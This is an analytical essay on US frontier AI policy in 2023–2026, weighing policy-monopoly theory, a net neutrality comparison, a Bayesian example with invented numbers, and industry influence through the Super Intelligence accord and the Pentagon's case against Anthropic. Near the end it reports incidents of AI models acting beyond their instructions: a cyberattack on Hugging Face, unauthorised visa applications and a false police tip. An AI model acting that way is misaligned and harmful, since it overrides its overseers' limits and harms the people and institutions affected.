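The claim that a monopoly would have resisted these reversals comes from the theory of policy monopolies. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) argues that policy subsystems slow change. A strong subsystem filters out information that does not fit its picture of the problem. Officials promoting pesticides to raise farm output once dismissed environmental damage as irrelevant, and supporters of nuclear power dismissed similar concerns in the same way. New presidents rarely have time to look past the specialists' account in thousands of fields, so policy mostly continues.

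In early 2025, Trump cancelled Biden's order before asking his advisers to review the consequences. If a policy monopoly of this kind had existed in frontier AI, new White House officials should have asked its members what to do with the reporting duty. Those members might have proposed narrowing the duty, renaming it or quietly delaying it. Trump could have satisfied his party by condemning the order while keeping the reports.

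The filtering was also weak in 2026. The dominant image of AI was a race with China, and a group whose position depended on that image would have had reason to play down the case for testing. Yet within a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, the director of the National Economic Council was publicly comparing AI models to drugs that need approval. The response was fast partly because the evidence was concrete, as programmers were already fixing the flaws that Mythos had found. Still, the warning met little organised resistance until the order was almost ready to sign.

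But Jones and Baumgartner add that the same strength that lets a subsystem resist small pressures makes change sudden when something finally disturbs it. A monopoly prevents reversals only while it is intact, so the third premise cannot rule out a monopoly that had just broken.

### Net neutrality, a field full of experts

Expert communities do not always prevent reversals, as the dispute over net neutrality shows. Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet access should not block, slow or favour particular websites. The power of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce it depends on two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" carries a user's information without changing it, as a telephone line does, and the FCC can regulate its provider extensively. An "information service" lets people store, process or retrieve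 information, and the FCC has much less power over it.

Internet access has features of both telecommunications and information services, and Linebaugh (2022), in *Net Neutrality Law*, traces how the FCC has alternated between the two classifications. By 2007 it was treating all broadband as an information service. In 2010 it tried to impose neutrality rules without changing the classification, and a court struck most of them down in 2014. In 2015, under President Obama, the commission reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and prohibited blocking, slowing and paid priority.

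The commission then reversed itself twice in seven years. In December 2017, under Trump, it undid the 2015 decision in a long-expected party-line vote, according to eWeek's *FCC Votes Along Party Lines to Regulate the Internet Under Title I*. In April 2024, under Biden, it restored the rules by three votes to two (Hamilton, 2024). Congress could have settled the matter by statute. The House voted 232 to 190 in April 2019 to bring back the 2015 rules, but the Senate never considered its version of the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Net Neutrality Debate*.

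All of this happened in a field with many specialists. The FCC (2024) dates the start of its work on the question to 2004, more than ten years before the 2015 decision. The lawyers listed in the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), which ended the 2024 rules, include representatives of broadband companies, state utility regulators, consumer advocates, think tanks and university law faculties. Many participants had been arguing about the same two definitions for years.

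Courts also made the reversals easier by deferring to the FCC. Until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and on that basis the same appeals court upheld both the 2015 rules and most of their repeal. Because the FCC's leadership changed with the president, this deference did not keep policy with one group of experts. After the Supreme Court's decision, the Sixth Circuit decided for itself that broadband is an information service, and wrote that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations".

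Net neutrality is a clear case of competing coalitions, with two durable expert groups that each got their way when their allies controlled the commission. It therefore contradicts the broad claim that reversals show the absence of a durable expert group. It is consistent with the narrower claim that a monopoly would have resisted reversal, because no side ever had a monopoly. Even if the AI reversals prove that there was no monopoly, they don't settle whether frontier AI policy had similar durable expert groups.

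Policy also changed less in practice than the list of reversals suggests. In August 2024 Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the information-service reading had been in place for all but three of the previous 28 years. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the 2024 rules never took effect, so the ruling against them changed nothing for companies or customers. Similarly, in AI, the reporting rule never became final and voluntary testing continued under both presidents.

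There are three reasons to doubt that frontier AI policy is a case like net neutrality, and the weakest is speed. The FCC repealed the 2015 net neutrality rules in December of Trump's first year and restored them in Biden's fourth, while Trump revoked the AI order within hours of returning to office. That difference comes mostly from the type of document, since commissioners have to adopt an order and give reasons that will hold up in court, while a president only has to sign one.

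More importantly, the opponents of net neutrality had a complete alternative ready and returned to a classification that the FCC had used for years. The opponents of Biden's AI order agreed that it should be revoked, but Trump gave his advisers six months to work out a replacement. This suggests that the order's opponents shared an objection but lacked the long-held programme that a mature coalition would have.

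The third reason is that Trump's White House changed its aim in 2026. It began by trying to remove federal burdens on frontier developers and later sought early access to their models. Coalitions seldom change their aims that quickly, although new evidence can make them do so. Obama's FCC also changed its approach in the middle of his presidency, but it kept the same goal and acted only after a court had rejected its earlier rules.

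### A duty that cost little to remove

The reporting duty was also unusually easy to give up. Commerce had not finished the rule that would have made reporting routine, and few companies exceeded the thresholds. No staff, grants or businesses depended on the reports. Presidents are more likely to change or revoke an order when its effects are this easy to undo. Breaking up the nuclear monopoly was much harder, because Congress had to move a licensing system and a large research programme to new agencies.

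A group of experts with real power might have decided not to fight the revocation, because Trump revoked 77 other actions in the same document and his party had made a public promise about this one. Experts who cared mainly about access to new models could have given up the reports to concentrate on saving the testing institute, which did survive. If so, the revocation is weak evidence about who controlled the field, since even a strong monopoly would sometimes give up a minor rule.

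The account is plausible for January 2025 but fits the following year poorly. The export directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer, and Commerce gave no public explanation. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Both decisions hurt a leading developer, and nobody has shown that a settled group of specialists wanted them. If such a group existed and was saving its influence for important matters, it should have used that influence here.

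### Never existed, collapsed or not yet formed

Even if the three premises are true with these qualifications, a field could lack a monopoly after a reversal for several reasons. It may never have had one, its monopoly may have collapsed, or it may be too young for its final arrangement to be visible. The table lists the evidence, inferred from Baumgartner and Jones's theory, that would distinguish these cases.

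| | Before the reversal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Never existed | Open dispute over who should decide | More changes whenever a president or party wants them |
| Collapsed | A period of deference, then rising outside interest | Former insiders competing with institutions that used to stay out |
| Not yet formed | Specialists and offices with unsettled tasks | Tasks and jurisdictions gradually becoming fixed |

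The size of a reversal doesn't show whether a policy monopoly existed. In *Agendas and Instability*, Jones and Baumgartner write that subsystems are continually appearing and disappearing, and that policy can change dramatically at either stage. A large reversal could therefore mean that a monopoly has just broken down or that several groups are still trying to build one.

The best argument that a policy monopoly collapsed is that events from 2023 onward roughly followed the usual sequence. White House staff, a few specialists and the leading companies worked out voluntary commitments in July 2023 and a binding order by October, with little public involvement. Their image of AI as a possible source of catastrophe was influential at the time. Then Republican politicians and technology lobbyists attacked the order, the image of a race with China became dominant, and a new president cancelled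 the order, which was the group's main achievement.

The reversals happened too quickly for much of a monopoly to have formed. The nuclear monopoly had about two decades of support or indifference from outsiders before its troubles began. The 2023 group had a few months, most of them before it had produced anything for outsiders to object to. A committee chair was questioning the 2023 order's legal basis within weeks of its publication. Jones and Baumgartner write that lasting arrangements often begin with a wave of enthusiasm, in which the government creates new institutions and hardly anyone speaks against them, but the 2023 order never had such a period.

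The newcomers who gained influence in January 2025 also do not fit Baumgartner and Jones's definition of a collapse, because they supported the industry and wanted fewer burdens on AI companies. They could count as outsiders if the monopoly belonged to safety specialists, but in the theory the specialists and the industry are on the same side. In the passage Hudson quotes, Baumgartner and Jones allow for degrees of collapse, so a small, partial monopoly may still have lost some of its influence.

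Whether a policy monopoly never existed or has not yet formed, nobody had one between 2023 and 2026, but the two readings have different implications for what comes next. If the field is still forming, we should expect offices to start keeping their tasks and new presidents to find it harder to redistribute them. The field may not become a monopoly, since a young subsystem can also develop into two coalitions or a loose network.

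There is some evidence that the field is young. *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic, 2025) cites research suggesting that a new subsystem takes up to a decade to mature. That decade ends in 2033 if counted from the 2023 order, or in 2027 if counted from the House's first AI caucus, which Jacobson and colleagues date to 2017. The 2023 starting point seems more reasonable for frontier models, because the earlier debates were mostly about other uses of AI.

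*Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems* (Ingold, Fischer and Cairney, 2017), a study of fracking policy in Switzerland and Britain, starts from the premise that people in a young field also have trouble telling who is on their side. American AI politics in 2026 fits that description. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured a federal testing system that other technology leaders resisted. Steve Bannon and dozens of other conservatives wanted compulsory tests, while the Republican White House insisted on voluntary ones. But old fields can have unlikely alliances too, particularly when a party is divided.

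The clearest test will come in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. If a Democratic president keeps voluntary testing and the agencies that run it, frontier AI policy will have started to settle. Another revocation on the first day would suggest that presidents still control the policy, or that two coalitions have formed and take turns controlling it.

### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much we can learn from the two reversals. It compares four descriptions of frontier AI policy: a stable monopoly, competing coalitions, a forming subsystem and presidential policymaking. Each starts with a 25% chance of being right.

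Suppose the likelihood of a first-day revocation is 0.2 under a stable monopoly, 0.7 under competing coalitions, 0.5 under a forming subsystem and 0.8 under presidential policymaking. Bayes' rule multiplies each description's starting chance by its likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. The products are 5, 17.5, 12.5 and 20, which add up to 55. The monopoly's share is 5 out of 55, or about 9%. Competing coalitions get about 32%, a forming subsystem 23% and presidential policymaking 36%.

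The revocation alone therefore counts against a monopoly but hardly distinguishes the other three explanations. The 2026 turn separates them better, because coalitions do not normally change course while the same party is in power. Suppose the probability of that turn is 0.1 under a stable monopoly, 0.2 under competing coalitions, 0.5 under a forming subsystem and 0.7 under presidential policymaking. Multiplying the previous probabilities of the four explanations by these figures and rescaling gives about 2%, 14%, 26% and 58%, respectively.

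The lower rows of the next table each change one assumption and show the result after both events.

| | Stable monopoly | Competing coalitions | Forming subsystem | Presidential policymaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After the revocation | 9% | 32% | 23% | 36% |
| After the 2026 turn | 2% | 14% | 26% | 58% |
| Monopoly starts at 70%, the others at 10% each | 13% | 13% | 23% | 51% |
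| Revocation is 0.5 likely under a monopoly | 5% | 14% | 25% | 56% |
| 2026 turn is 0.3 likely under presidential policymaking | 3% | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 2026 turn counts as half a piece of evidence | 5% | 22% | 25% | 48% |

The probability of a stable monopoly stays low under any single change in the table, but not under every combination of changes. Someone might start out 70% confident in a monopoly and think the reporting duty was so easy to remove that even a monopoly had a 0.5 chance of letting it go. If they also think Mythos would have produced the 2026 turn under any arrangement, the turn is not evidence either way, and they would end up 64% confident in a monopoly. Anyone who disagrees has to show that the starting confidence was too high or that the turn was more than a response to Mythos.

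The lead for presidential policymaking is much less secure. It depends on giving the 2026 turn a likelihood of 0.7 under that explanation, which is generous. A president free of specialists could also have ignored Mythos, ordered compulsory tests or left everything to the companies. "The president decides" fits those choices as well as it fits a voluntary 30-day review, so the review supports it less than it first appears to. Lowering the likelihood to 0.3 puts the explanation that a subsystem is forming very slightly ahead.

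The calculation also treats the two events as independent once we know which description is right, but they are not fully independent. The same president made both decisions with many of the same advisers, so a single fact about that White House, such as a dislike of settled procedures, could explain both. The revocation also helped create the conditions for the later turn, because ending compulsory reports left the government with less information about new models and more reason to seek access when Mythos appeared.

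The second set of likelihoods should therefore give the probability of the 2026 turn given that the revocation had already happened. A monopoly that had failed to stop the revocation was probably weak, so the probability of another sudden change would be higher than 0.1. If it is 0.3, the final probability of the monopoly description is 6% instead of 2%. The last row of the table applies a cruder correction to all four descriptions, taking the square root of each second likelihood. Presidential policymaking then falls from 58% to 48%, and competing coalitions rises from 14% to 22%.

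The largest problem is that none of the four descriptions is of a monopoly that existed in 2023 and then collapsed. Suppose we add that possibility, give all five a prior probability of 20%, and assign the collapsed monopoly a likelihood of 0.9 for the revocation and 0.5 for the 2026 turn. Its posterior probability is then about 32%, second only to presidential policymaking. If its prior is 5% and the others share the rest equally, its posterior is about 9%.

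The reversals don't settle whether 5% or 20% is the better starting figure, because the collapse of a policy monopoly would also produce reversals. The choice depends on whether outsiders deferred to the small group behind the 2023 order before Trump revoked it. Outsiders were challenging the group's authority within two months of the order, so 5% fits the evidence better than 20%.

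## Whether the leading AI companies kept control through the reversals

The leading AI companies may have held a policy monopoly that outlasted every order. Outsiders did not defer to the officials and specialists behind the 2023 order, but those people may never have been in charge. The same few companies dealt with the White House under both presidents, and neither president required developers to get a federal licence before releasing a model.

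Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to Biden in July 2023 and signed an accord with Trump in September 2026. Nvidia also signed the accord, and had joined the earlier commitments two months after the others. The sixth signer, xAI, was new in July 2023. Baumgartner and Jones expect a policy monopoly to include the industry and friendly officials, so their theory also fits a monopoly controlled by these companies better than one controlled by safety specialists.

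### Access, influence and control

A policy monopoly requires control over outcomes, which means that the companies usually get the decision they want, even when officials or the public want something else. Influence over a text means only that a company's wording or objections changed the document. Access means only that officials listen to a company before they decide, and it is common under every arrangement because officials need information about new models that only the developers have.

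If the companies had control, we should see them agree on the main questions, defeat proposals they all dislike, keep other institutions out of policymaking and settle disputes with officials privately. Repeated government decisions that damaged leading developers would be strong evidence against control, as would the companies' failure to get rules they had asked for. One defeat would not be enough, since even a dominant interest sometimes loses.

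The table applies these distinctions to earlier episodes.

| Episode | Access | Influence over the text | Control over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of July 2023 | Yes | Very likely, since the companies had to agree to it | Unclear |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Yes | Not established | No, the Senate removed it |
| Sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, 2025 | Yes | Not established | Largely, for one company on one decision |
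| Signing called off in May 2026 | Yes | Probably, as the testing period fell from 90 days to 30 | A delay of 12 days |
| Export directive on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Little sign of it | No | No |

### The accord that Zuckerberg drafted

The best evidence for company control is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who had sat together at a state dinner for China's president the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that they discussed concerns about AI regulation.

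Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that *Politico* confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of controls:

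1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unprompted.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
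4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use (NDTV Profit, 2026). The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that administration officials later met the six companies and set a deadline for external auditing, which would fill one of the gaps.

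A company head had drafted the president's main document on AI safety. That is about as much influence as a company can have over a text, but it is weaker evidence of control over policy because the document is not binding. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. The promises may still have some legal effect, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat breaking a public promise as a deceptive practice.

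The accord would be better evidence of control if it had prevented a binding law, but no AI safety bill was close to a House vote in September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Johnson was a useful person to persuade because the speaker largely decides which bills reach the House floor, but he will lose the speakership in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House.

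### What researchers mean by capture

Researchers describe a regulator as captured when it serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek out regulation and benefit from it, for example through licensing rules that keep competitors out. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say they think scholars have often diagnosed capture too readily. They say a convincing case has to identify the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules instead of using them against competitors.

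The accord meets part of that standard. Reporters have documented what Zuckerberg did, but showing that he changed policy is much harder. Trump had opposed new AI rules since returning to office and might have settled for voluntary promises even without a draft from Meta.

Research on AI companies explains how they might gain influence better than it measures how much they have. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned the industry's influence on academic research. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation, known as corrosive capture. They were describing how they thought influence worked, so these counts don't measure how often companies got their way.

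Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Araz Taeihagh argue in *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?* (2024) that large technology companies are unusual because they own the technology and also take part in every stage of making policy about it. A company can draw attention to a danger, propose the remedy and lobby for it. This helps explain why the companies kept their access to policymakers after a change of president.

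### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Several people in and around the Trump administration make a different charge, closer to Stigler's. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to capture its regulators. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a moat, or barrier against competitors, according to AI Central, a newsletter that holds a similar view.

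The newsletter's case against the accord is based on a line that allows for Congress to turn the four layers into law later. The signers already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so such a law would require little new work from them. Smaller companies and developers who publish their models' weights would have to build all of this from scratch. The signers would in effect have written the rules and complied with them before anyone else had to.

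Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks in October 2025 that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also cited the revenue test in SB 53, a California bill that Anthropic had supported.

A hypothetical example shows how much SB 53's revenue test matters. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion, 2% for one with $500 million and 20% for one with $50 million. Without an exemption, the smallest company would pay 1,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. SB 53's test would spare the smallest company most of the cost, but a company just over the law's $500 million line would still pay about 100 times as large a share as the largest.

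A safety law's exemptions therefore determine whether it protects large companies. The accord has no exemptions because it imposes no duties. Critics could reasonably object to a future law that copied the four layers without a revenue test, but Congress has not passed such a law, so their charge is still a prediction about what the companies will ask for and get.

### The Defense Department's case against Anthropic

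The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over military uses of Anthropic's model Claude is the strongest evidence against company control. In March 2026, after this dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that no American company had publicly received the designation before. Anthropic's executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars in business.

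The government argued that it was reacting to contract terms it could not accept, because restrictions on Claude might disable military systems during operations. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, violating its right to free speech. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results.

In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them and had no real basis to believe it would sabotage its own model. That ruling is still in effect, but it covers only one of the designations.

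On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court reasoned that the software was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic because the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The court also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused to do for the government, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. The majority did not think the law required malicious intent.

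Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

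The appeals court's reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Every developer that sells to the government and limits how customers use its models now has less bargaining power than it did in February. This weakens one possible defense of the industry-monopoly view, that the government punished the one company that would not cooperate and left the others in charge.

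Amodei signed the accord beside Trump four days after losing in the appeals court. He clearly had access to the president, but that access had not got the designation lifted.

### An inquiry and a demand without a penalty

The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) links the investigation to recent incidents in which models acted beyond their instructions. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

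Two weeks later the commission subpoenaed both companies, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. The subpoenas cover documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the commission reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives.

The inquiry is moderate evidence against the view that the leading companies kept control. A captured agency would be unlikely to demand documents from them. But an investigation can end without a penalty, and the FTC has announced no findings. Ferguson's motives may also differ from those of people who want safety rules, since he suspects the companies of using safety against their competitors.

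Ferguson is also one of four officials leading the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is separate from the similarly named Justice Department task force. On 9 October the force's leaders announced that every AI company had to immediately report incidents involving its models and to repair the damage, which they described as "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) explain in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

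The force's statement cited the accord as one of its foundations and told companies to "honor their obligations". The accord's four layers do not include reporting anything to the government. Ten days after the signing, officials were using the accord, which Zuckerberg had drafted, to support a duty it did not contain. The companies had influenced the wording, but this did not give them control over how the government used it.

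*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But Curi and colleagues found no mention of a penalty for companies that stay silent. The force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the force's leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, will build the reporting system, and that attendees did not discuss new laws or rules. If the force has a working system that companies cannot ignore when the period ends in mid-February 2027, the case that the companies kept control will be even weaker.

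### Companies that asked for more regulation

The companies also disagree about what they want, as they did over the testing order in May 2026. According to AI Central, in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, while OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California.

The accord was weaker than what either company had requested in public. The companies may have wanted binding rules and failed to get them, which would be evidence against their control of policy. Or they may have asked for rules because they did not expect to get them, and so could look responsible without being bound. They may also have signed because a weak agreement seemed better than none. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, according to Basu, treated the goal as achieved.

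A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress offers some evidence of what the company wanted in private. *Politico* published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes its main provisions. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws.

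Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft is some evidence that Anthropic meant its public requests. It would have let the government block models in court, whereas neither the accord nor the June 2026 order lets the government stop a release. But Anthropic had also chosen a high standard of proof and relief from some state laws, so its private terms were easier on developers than its public calls for oversight might suggest.

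Sending a draft to Congress suggests access and is an attempt to influence legislation, but there is no sign yet that the attempt succeeded. A month after the leak, the revised FRONTIER Act proposed to let states keep stricter rules, the opposite of what industry groups had sought.

### The missing licence

The one real sign that the companies kept control is that no developer needs a federal licence to release a frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the June 2026 order would have made government review compulsory, but the final version ruled out licensing. If the companies had jointly stopped the compulsory version, they would have controlled the most important outcome of the year.

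The evidence does not show that the leading AI companies kept control through the reversals. White House staff had already distanced themselves from drug-style approval before Sacks called the president, and Trump had his own reasons to dislike licensing. The result would probably have been the same even if no company had lobbied him.

Inaction is also the usual result in Washington. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues and found that about 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. A side's money was only weakly linked to its success, while defenders of existing policy had a large advantage. Frontier developers already needed no licence, and they could keep that position without controlling policy as long as Congress was divided and the president was unwilling to act.

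The companies could not defend that position everywhere, since California's SB 53 still applies to them. An industry with a policy monopoly would have kept the states from regulating it, as the nuclear industry and its allies in Washington largely did until the late 1960s.
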